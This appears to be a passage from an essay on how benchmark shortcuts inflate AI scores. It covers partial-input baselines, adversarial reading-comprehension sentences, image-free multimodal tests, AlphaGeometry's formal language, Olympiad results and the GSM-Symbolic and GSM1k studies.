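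Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN and SQuAD to be better made. CNN's makers had replaced every name with a code, so knowing about a famous person was no help. In SQuAD, the answer is a stretch of text from the passage, so without the passage there is nothing to copy. (The F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words.)

A year earlier, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had found a weakness in SQuAD that withholding the passage cannot reveal. They ended each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. A program drafted these sentences by altering the question, adding a stock answer of the right grammatical type, and turning the result into a statement. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign" and produced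 "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

The average F1 score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when researchers added distracting sentences to the passages. One model had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it switched to Jeff Dean after the researchers added that Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.

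People also did worse, falling from 92.6 to 79.5, but this drop overstates how much the added sentences misled them. For each question, Jia and Liang counted the worst result from up to five added sentences, so one careless mistake was enough to lower the score. With one randomly chosen sentence, people lost 3.4 points, while the 16 models lost about 29 on average.

Presumably, few of the original passages contained a second sentence that closely resembled the question, so a model could often succeed by finding the sentence that shared the most words with the question. Whoever picked the passages had unintentionally left out most of the sentences that would have misled such a model.

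Some shortcuts need both the question and the passage, so testing a model on only one of them does not reveal the shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* gives an extreme example using an invented version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence. The code words A and B together mean that the second sentence follows from the first, while A and F mean that it contradicts the first. A model that sees only one sentence has to guess, but with both it can score 100% from the code words without understanding either sentence.

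### An argument test with nothing left after the clues

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which a system reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two assumptions connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

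BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs. Untrained people averaged 80%, and trained people 91%. Niven and Kao were suspicious of BERT's score because the test item about Google seems to require some knowledge of monopolies and search engines, which nobody had given BERT.

The word "not" was again a clue. In 64% of items it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. In the test portion it was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other clues too. Niven and Kao found weaker ones in common words such as "is" and "do". When they hid the claim and the reason, BERT's best run still chose correctly 71% of the time.

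They account for the remaining six points by adding the four that BERT gained from seeing the reason to the two it gained from seeing the claim. Adding up the best runs of different experiments is unreliable. Their next experiment is much more convincing. For every item, they made a second version with the opposite claim, here that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and swapped the right and wrong assumptions. Each clue word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is what guessing gives.

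Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for a BERT model trained on 1,210 arguments full of clues to the right answers, but their result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from arguments without those clues.

The 71% shows only that BERT could have earned most of its score from the assumptions alone, but the balanced items showed that it did. On SNLI, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 70% from the second sentence alone and 91% from both, but the edited items of Srikanth and Rudinger suggest that it mostly did use both sentences when it had them. SNLI's far larger training set may be part of the reason. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* covers more tasks and finds that reliance on clues in part of the input varies with the task and the data.

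*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model relies on a particular clue when it looks for the error in a record of another system's work. The researchers move the clue and leave the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the clue.

### Harder replacements and newer models

Test makers responded with items meant to defeat shortcuts. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote sentence pairs over three rounds to try to make the best models fail. In the last two rounds, RoBERTa scored about 43% when given both sentences and about 42% when given only the second, so the first sentence hardly helped it.

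In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six newer models on the third and hardest round. The larger ones did far better than a BERT model trained for the task, but none scored above 70%. These were base models, without the later training that produces chat and reasoning models, so current systems probably score higher. On some of the other inference tests, the best models reached 80–90%.

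The newer models also had much less opportunity to learn the writers' habits. The 2018 systems had trained on hundreds of thousands of items by the same writers. Madaan and colleagues gave their models only a handful of worked examples, and scores levelled off at about ten examples. The tests could still have been in the models' general training data, but the researchers found almost no benefit from this in two models they trained themselves. They also read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people had given the same answer as the model.

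The clues remain when a language model replaces the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained on SNLI's second sentences alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4.

Tests of common sense had a similar history. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. A typical item says that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it's too large, and asks what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer, which was meant to prevent systems from relying on word association. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% accuracy by 2019.

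In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues suspected that programs were using shortcuts, and built a much larger replacement test. They paid crowd workers to write new items, trained 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the collection, and discarded items that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few such items were left, which reduced the collection from about 47,000 items to 12,282. In one discarded item, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can solve it by matching "loved" with "exciting", since both are positive words. In one of the items they kept, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

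The best model in 2019 got 79.1% on WinoGrande, against 94.0% for people, and GPT-4 later reached 87.5%. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do as well when the items are reworded so that the missing word comes last. Every model they tested on the full set did worse. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family. Guessing would score 50%.

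| Model family | Original items, smallest to largest | Paraphrased items, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (7 to 65 billion parameters) | 70% to 77% | 58% to 67% |
| Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) | 69% to 78% | 58% to 70% |
| Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion) | 68% to 66% | 59% to 56% |
| OPT (1.3 to 66 billion) | 60% to 69% | 53% to 58% |
| Pythia (1 to 12 billion) | 54% to 63% | 53% to 52% |

The drop from one column to the other is hard to interpret because the scoring changed too. The score for the original items used the probability the model assigned to the words after the gap, while the score for the paraphrases used the probability it assigned to the candidate answer. Gevers and colleagues think this change may explain part of the drop. Memorisation explains little of it, since only 22 of the 1,267 original items were in Llama 1's training data and the models did not do significantly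 better on them.

Comparing gains within each column avoids the scoring problem. The larger Llama models kept their whole advantage on the paraphrases, the largest OPT model kept about half, and Pythia's nine-point gain disappeared. Two families can therefore show the same gain on a benchmark, one because its larger models are better at the task and the other for reasons that no longer help when the wording changes.

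Newer systems still rely partly on what is plausible. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models follow a sentence's structure when its content is implausible. On hard questions about complex sentences, Claude scored 16–18% without extended reasoning and about 60% with it. On easy questions about equally complex sentences, reasoning added 49 points when the content was implausible and 14 when it was plausible, so Claude depended less on plausibility with reasoning. Gemini and DeepSeek instead gained more on the plausible sentences.

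Counting clue words thus seems to have been a problem mainly in systems trained on one flawed dataset. The tests themselves still had the old fault, which reappeared once models could take pictures as input.

### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

MMMU is a set of college-level questions that come with images. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports a similar 51.2% for MMMU, and 66.7% for AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

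Brown and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can pass a test without using everything it is given. It may already know the answer, as with a question about the height of a refrigerator, or it may learn a pattern in the test. CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer. Books were the answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase was the answer in none of the 42 that mentioned one.

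To find out whether models were answering without the images by using general knowledge or patterns in the test itself, researchers split each test into five parts. They trained a text-only model on the questions and answers from four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown on video, training raised the text-only score from 24.7% to 42.7%. It barely changed the score on MMMU, so success there without the image comes mostly from knowledge.

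They also measured how much of a *gain* needed the video. They trained a video model on 10,000 practice questions made from VSI-Bench's templates:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the video | 36.7% | 57.1% | 20.4 points |
| Without the video | 25.9% | 44.7% | 18.8 points |

A developer could have announced a 20-point improvement in spatial understanding when a model that never saw the video could have improved almost as much. After the researchers removed the 54% of questions with the most predictable answers, the gains were 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it. More of the improvement now depended on the video, but a model could still achieve about two-thirds of it without watching.

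On MMMU, by contrast, using a larger language model raised the score more than adding the images did. A rising score can therefore reflect a real gain in knowledge, even though the test is supposed to measure something else.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report in *Mirage* that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the researchers removed the images without telling them. The share was highest on medical questions. The models often described the missing picture in detail, so their written reasoning didn't reveal that they had seen no image. Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its score, which suggests that the usual blind test underestimates how well models can score without the images.

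The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses, though. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random without them. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores reduces that to 45%, which is still a lot. The first step in making MMMU-Pro was to remove the questions that text-only models could answer, but newer models could still answer nearly half of the rest without images.

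Asadi and colleagues then discarded every MMMU-Pro question that any of three models had answered without the image, which left 428 of 1,730. Luck matters here too, since three models guessing independently would remove about 58% of the questions, compared with the 75% actually removed. On the remaining 428, the models scored 67.1%, 68.2% and 72.8% with the images, and one of them scored no lower than it had on the full test. The models evidently got a great deal from the images, even though much of the original test did not require them. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

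*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that you can't tell from an answer alone whether a model ignored the picture it was given. Comparing its answers with and without the picture gives some indication, but an unchanged score is ambiguous. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely affected three open models on three tasks, but on one of those tasks the models scored zero either way. On other tasks, they lost up to 60 points. In a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, one model scored 100% without any images.

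Some test questions come with several pictures but can be answered from one picture or from the text alone. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes an audit of 32,688 multi-picture questions from 19 public benchmarks, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did much of the checking. A single picture was enough for 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone for another 3.0%. For MaRVL, which asks whether a statement is true of a pair of images, the combined figure was 55.8%.

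Test designers can write questions that require the picture, and the leading models of mid-2026 did badly on one such set. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 items, some of which involve scanning a whole image or following a path through it. People averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved nine items at its highest reasoning setting, more than any other model tested. It solved two with reasoning switched off, and also two when the researchers withheld the image.

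## Olympiad geometry in a restricted formal language

The makers of language and picture tests left shortcuts in them by accident. In Olympiad geometry, researchers simplified the task openly by rewriting each problem in a formal language before their program worked on it.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition in which school students write proofs for six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In January 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a program that solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems after they were rewritten in a restricted formal language. The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of the 30. Much simpler programs have since done about as well on the same rewritten problems, and newer AI models have worked without the rewriting.

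### How AlphaGeometry works

AlphaGeometry combines a small neural network with a hand-written deduction program. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with the ancient theorem that if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the angles opposite them.

A person first translates the problem from English into AlphaGeometry's language. One problem gives a triangle ABC with AB = AC and asks for a proof that the angles at B and C are equal. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, write the given part as `triangle a b c; a b = a c`. The part that the program has to prove, `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, follows a question mark. It means that the angle between lines BA and BC equals the angle between lines CB and CA.

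The original language had only nine kinds of statement, for example that two segments have the same length, three points lie on one line, or four points lie on one circle.

Next, the symbolic engine derives new facts by applying a fixed list of rules of the form "if these statements are true, so is this one" and by doing algebra on lengths, angles and ratios. For instance, it can derive b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because a + c equals both 2b and 2d. The engine alternates between rules and algebra until it reaches the goal or runs out of new facts, which takes from a few seconds to a few minutes.

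With the isosceles triangle, the engine runs out of new facts to deduce. The neural network then suggests a point, D, halfway between B and C. This creates two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD, with three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can show that the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, the network and the engine take turns, and the program tries many suggestions at once.

Mathematicians call such a point an auxiliary construction. Trinh and colleagues treat finding it as the main difficulty, since there are infinitely many points to add and few of them help. To teach the network, they generated random diagrams and had the engine derive facts from them. They then traced each proof to find points that it used but that weren't needed to state the fact, and these became examples of useful additions. This gave them 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which had extra points.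 They used no human-written problems, and none of the 30 test problems were in the data, so AlphaGeometry could not have memorised the answers.

They also tested parts of the system separately:

| Method | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing a full proof | 0 |
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Rules and algebra (the complete engine) | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
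| Engine, with the trained network (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

The engine alone could solve more than half of the problems that AlphaGeometry solved. With the network, AlphaGeometry also solved 11 of the 16 problems that the engine could not solve alone, which looks like a substantial contribution from machine learning.

### What the language left out

AlphaGeometry's original language could express 66% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, according to Chervonyi and colleagues. Trinh and colleagues give 75%, after excluding combinatorial geometry. The language could not express inequalities, moving points or questions about the size of an angle. The 30-problem benchmark included only problems that the language could express, so it did not test AlphaGeometry on the rest.

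This selection greatly affected the comparison with people. Chervonyi and colleagues later used all 45 geometry problems from those 25 years, splitting some in two to make 50. The original AlphaGeometry solved 27 of the 50, while the average bronze medallist would have solved 27.1 and the average gold medallist 40.9. The program was close to the average gold medallist on the problems that suited its language, but level with the average bronze medallist on the full set. Geometry also made up only 45 of the Olympiad's 150 problems over the period.

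Translation can also lose part of a problem. AlphaGeometry never used one of the conditions in its version of Problem 1 from 2004, and Trinh and colleagues report that it had found a more general theorem. But the original problem requires a point P to lie between B and C, while the general theorem only guarantees that P is on the line through them.

Even so, a contestant who learned AlphaGeometry's notation would presumably find most of the 30 problems about as hard as they were before translation, since the translator usually hasn't supplied the extra points. Basic methods give a very different result on the translated problems.

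### Simple methods on the same 30 problems

In 1978 the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a way to prove geometry theorems by algebra. It turns the given facts and the goal into equations between coordinates, then checks by a fixed procedure whether the goal follows. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). Then AB = AC means

x² + y² = (x − 1)² + y²

which simplifies to x = 1/2. The angles at B and C are equal if y/x = y/(1 − x), and this is true when x = 1/2. The proof needs no midpoint, and no insight about where to put one.

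Wu's method can in principle decide all 30 problems, as Trinh and colleagues acknowledge. The designers left out inequalities and kept statements that turn into equations, which restricted the test to problems for which a complete procedure already existed. In practice, the equations can become too large for a computer's memory. Trinh and colleagues gave an existing version of the method 48 hours per problem and reported that it solved ten.

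Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, and it solved 15 problems, about as many as the average Olympiad contestant. Running on a laptop, it solved 14 of them within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. They had translated the problems by hand for a different geometry program, which could not express four of them, so Wu's method solved 15 of the 26 problems it could be tested on.

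Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, run together without the network, solved 21 problems with a limit of five minutes each. Sinha and colleagues call this combination classic, which is a little generous because Trinh and colleagues had built the engine's algebra for AlphaGeometry, and that algebra had doubled the number of problems the older rules could solve. Still, 21 is only four fewer than the full system solved. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, so AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solved 27.

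Almost two years after AlphaGeometry, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reported the baseline that most directly challenges the network. The program used an engine with extra points, as AlphaGeometry did, but chose the points at random. If the engine failed, the program added some random points and ran it again, up to 4,096 times. It solved 25 of the 30 problems, the number first reported for AlphaGeometry. Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24, because its published proof for Problem 1 of 2020 assumes without justification that three points lie on a line.

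A hand-written heuristic called HAGeo then replaced most of the random choices. It computes the coordinates of possible new points and gives priority to those with an unexpected property, such as a point where three lines happen to meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. With HAGeo, the system solved 28 problems, and an Olympiad gold medallist checked the proofs.

Duan and colleagues also built a faster engine, so these results don't show that AlphaGeometry's network was useless. On the same machine, AlphaGeometry's engine averaged 42.77 seconds per problem and theirs averaged 1.75, more than 20 times faster. A program with a faster engine can test far more points in the time available, so it can succeed even if it chooses them badly.

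The new engine can also give one point two names, a common trick in geometry. Suppose lines *a* and *b* cross at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to define a point Y where *a* meets the circle, prove that Y is on *b*, and conclude that X and Y are the same point. AlphaGeometry's first engine could not do this because it treated points with different names as different points.

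A fair test of the network would compare it with randomly chosen points on the same engine, and neither paper's main results include that comparison. On the original engine, the network solved seven more problems than the hand-written rules of the time. But those rules were rigid. For example, one added a particular third midpoint whenever two others were present. They may therefore have been a weaker baseline than random choice.

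Chervonyi and colleagues give some indirect evidence from AlphaGeometry2, the program's successor. When its network made only its most likely suggestion each time, with no search, it solved two of the 26 problems that needed extra points. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved nine. Most of the system's success thus depended on trying many points. After just 250 steps of training, one of its networks could help solve 27 of the 50 problems, although the engine solves 16 of those by itself. Learning probably helped AlphaGeometry find good points sooner, but the 30-problem test is poorly suited to measuring how much, because adding random points is enough to solve nearly all of it.

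### A harder set of problems

Duan and colleagues suspected that the 30 problems were too few and too easy, so they assembled 409 others from olympiads and similar competitions. Users of a Chinese mathematics app had rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 7. The new problems average 3.47 and the old ones 2.85. The table gives the share of problems each method solved. The numbers in the column headings are how many sets of extra points the program could try.

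| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 | HAGeo, 2,048 | HAGeo, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% | 92.5% |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39.3% | 55.4% | 77.7% | 83.0% |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 40.8% | 50.7% |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 11.6% | 16.3% |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| All | 409 | 43.3% | 49.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |

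Random points again did at least as well as AlphaGeometry, though the same caveat about the engine applies. AlphaGeometry was also at a disadvantage because Duan and colleagues ran it on one 64-core machine with a much narrower search than in the original experiments, which used 10,000 processors.

The comparison between random points and HAGeo is cleaner, since both use the new engine and the same number of attempts. HAGeo solved 263 problems, while random choice solved 204, and only 218 with four times as many attempts. Choosing good points is therefore a skill, and it matters more on this set than on the original 30, where it added three problems. But HAGeo's skill came from people, who wrote the rules it uses to pick promising points.

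The harder set has the same selection problem. Duan and colleagues started with more than 2,000 problems and could express only about half in their formal language. They asked GPT-4o to translate the problems, but it produced a version that passed a numerical check for fewer than 20% of them, and people corrected the rest by hand. Even the lowest percentages in the table therefore cover only problems that could be expressed in that language.

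### Putting the translation back

AlphaGeometry2 could express some problems that the first version's language had left out. Its designers added statements about moving points and about sums of lengths and angles, as well as problems that require finding a value. They also allowed a point to depend on three or more conditions at once. The expanded language covered 88% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. It still excluded some problems, including those involving solid geometry, inequalities or an unspecified number of points.

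The new system solved 42 of the 50 problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. It could not express six of the eight problems it missed, so it solved 42 of the 44 it attempted. Its designers had also trained larger networks on about 300 million theorems, let several searches share the facts they proved, and rewritten the engine. On 25 problems that the engine could not solve alone, the old version took almost 20 minutes on average to derive everything it could, and the new version took under four seconds.

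To automate the translation, Chervonyi and colleagues translated several dozen problems by hand and gave them as examples to Gemini, Google's general language model. Gemini then translated each new problem five times and combined the attempts into a final version. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express. A separate program found a suitable diagram for 43 of the 44.

With Gemini's translations alone, AlphaGeometry2 could have solved at most 33 of the 50 problems, or 66%, so the 84% must have depended partly on people. (The first language's coverage was also 66%, by coincidence.) The separate translator made up only part of the loss, which is roughly what Brooks's argument predicts.

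Chervonyi and colleagues say that translation often means reformulating the problem, which takes mathematical knowledge. For example, Problem 2 of the 2026 Olympiad describes two points, K and L, inside a triangle ABC using three equations between angles. Each equation involves both points, so neither can be drawn before the other. The original AlphaGeometry needed every point to be defined in terms of earlier ones.

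The solution in Evan Chen (2026), *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, begins by extending BK and CL to meet the opposite sides of the triangle at X and Y. The three equations then become statements that certain groups of four points lie on circles. A translator could now draw X and Y first and find K and L where a line crosses a circle, which the original language could express. But the translator would then have added two points and supplied the first idea of the proof.

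Google DeepMind used AlphaGeometry2 at the 2024 Olympiad together with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the general mathematical language Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that Lean's library then lacked so much basic geometry that many problems were impractical even to state. AlphaGeometry2 therefore handled the geometry problem, and experts translated the other five into Lean by hand. The two systems solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score, after two to three days of computing.

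### Proofs from the ordinary text

At first, general language models could not match these systems. Chervonyi and colleagues reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of the 50 geometry problems.

In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the competition's coordinators graded the answers and awarded 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to the company's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), the 2024 systems had needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language, while Deep Think worked from the official text and finished within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours per session.

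OpenAI announced the same score for its own model. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the company had not entered the competition but tested its model on the problems under the contestants' rules, without the internet or other tools. About one in ten of the 630 human contestants won gold that year.

Simon Willison notes in a blog post that both models solved Problems 1 to 5. These included the geometry problem, about two intersecting circles, which was Problem 2 on the IMO's official list. HAGeo also solved it in under 20 seconds after people had translated it, so a hand-written method could evidently find the proof. The general models also had to interpret the problem, and they wrote their own proofs without a deduction engine.

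A year later, AI systems got full marks. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems in the 2026 contest. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) adds that Huawei announced the same result for its system Celia. Companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and the companies had to return answers within a set time. RedNote said that it allowed no human intervention and that the Olympiad's organisers graded its answers. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

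AFP also reports that Deedy Das, a partner at an investment firm, gave the 2026 problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all scored 42 out of 42. This is weaker evidence than an official result. Evan Chen's solutions were online by 17 July, several days before AFP reported the test, so a model with web access might have found them.

Evan Chen's proof of the 2026 geometry problem, the one about K and L, introduces eight extra points. The crucial ones are two midpoints that do not appear in the problem statement. A model might have found a different proof, perhaps with coordinates, but a perfect score still means that the systems took a problem in ordinary words, decided how to represent it and proved the result. In 2024, doing this had required a translator, an engine and a trained network.

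One or two geometry problems a year are too few to compare these models' solve rate with AlphaGeometry2's 84%. But the models also solved the algebra, number theory and combinatorics problems, which AlphaGeometry could not represent. Specialised geometry software has become less necessary in formal mathematics too. Axiom's Lean prover has no geometry engine, but to the company's surprise it solved a Euclidean geometry problem from the 2025 Putnam, a competition for university students (Axiom, 2026).

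### How much of the score belonged to the designers

AlphaGeometry originally solved 25 problems, all of which a person had first translated into its formal language. The human-written engine alone could solve 14 of them. Hand-written rules for adding points raised the total to 18, so the network's advantage over the best alternative its makers tried was seven problems, or 28% of the 25. A faster engine with randomly added points later also solved 25, so the network was not essential for that score. This case fits well with Roitblat's claim that designers simplify a problem until existing methods can handle it. Much of the simplification came from the formal language, which suited a method from 1978 almost as well as the new one.

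The change from 2024 to 2026 fits his claim much less well. For the 2025 models, nobody rewrote the Olympiad problem, chose its relevant facts or limited the allowed moves to nine kinds of statement. The designers' work on each problem fell to roughly zero while the score rose, as we would expect from Sutton's account of general methods.

Some of the work did shift to the designers, as Brooks would expect. Willison notes that Google gave Deep Think extra training for this kind of mathematics, a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. This help prepared the model for a type of test, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 35 points it added. But human contestants prepare in much the same way, with past problems and coaches, and the hints could not have contained the answers to problems that were still secret.

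Olympiad problem-setters still make the task easier for every contestant, human or machine. They choose problems that a talented teenager can solve in about an hour and a half using school mathematics, and they usually state exactly what to prove. A mathematician working on an open problem doesn't know whether a short proof exists, or even whether the statement is true.

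## Mathematics questions and puzzles with altered wording

School word problems also state exactly what to find, and nearly every number in them is needed for the answer. Researchers can add an irrelevant fact so that the solver has to decide what to ignore. They can also change the names, numbers or size of a problem to see whether a model has learned a method or only memorized the published questions.

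Much of this work starts from GSM8K, the set of school problems that Bean and colleagues judged generally valid. Its 1,319 test questions need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and by 2024 the best models got about 95% of them right.

### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote a question about a boy named Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of those are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is

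44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 44 + 58 + 88 = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both took the five small ones away:

44 + 58 + (88 − 5) = 185

Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, suspect that the models were trained on many similar problems in which the last number had to be subtracted.

GSM-Symbolic built its test from 100 GSM8K questions. It turned each one into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in the blanks 50 different ways, which gave 5,000 questions. Further versions added one or two clauses that affect the answer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The first extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. Adding a second clause, which takes 25% off any bill above $10, reduces it to $18. A final version, GSM-NoOp,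 added a clause that doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the kiwis being counted are small.

The table shows five of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One relevant clause added | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
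| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The irrelevant clause lowered scores by far the most. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. But the models' scores also differ much more in the last column than in the first. Gemma 2 9B is eight points behind GPT-4o on the original questions and 41 points behind on the ones with an irrelevant clause. The original test understated GPT-4o's advantage over the smaller model.

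Some of the added clauses are also less clearly irrelevant than the one about small kiwis. One question asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, assuming the donation was mentioned for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to machines.

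### New names and numbers

The drops in the second column of the table are small and have received more attention than they deserve. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the 50 scores on altered sets, possibly because the originals were in the training data. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the altered sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B.

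Chance would produce a spread of that size. If a model gets each question right with probability p, its score on n questions has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.79 and n = 100, the expected standard deviation is 4.1 points, and Gemma's actual figure was 3.0. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison, because someone who understands a question should solve every version of it and show almost no variation. That is a reasonable standard for perfect understanding, but people make slips too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues assume without testing that these slips would be very rare. They concede that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of their critics, Desi Ivanova and colleagues.

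Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran this part of the study on 20 of the original models and found a significant change in only eight. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals. The effect disappeared in four of the eight models after accounting for this, so some models seem to have had trouble with the arithmetic rather than the unfamiliar question. A non-significant drop can still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. But the result is weak support for the claim that language models cannot reason.

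### A fresh copy of the test

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new test, GSM1k, to resemble GSM8K as closely as possible. The writers used no language models, and reviewers discarded any problem if two people disagreed about its answer. The final 1,205 problems matched GSM8K in the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers.

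The researchers then checked that the copy was no harder than GSM8K. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. Other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two language models that predate GSM8K scored about the same on both tests.

Scores fell by up to about 8 points on the new problems. With more than 1,200 questions in each test, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on the new test. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the questions.

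The strongest models hardly dropped, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues think strong models probably learn to solve such problems even if they have seen the test. They think it less likely that the developers of these models kept the test out of the training data more carefully, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected that model alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. Memorisation therefore inflated some GSM8K scores, but by much less than models have improved on the test overall.

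### Edits that call for another method

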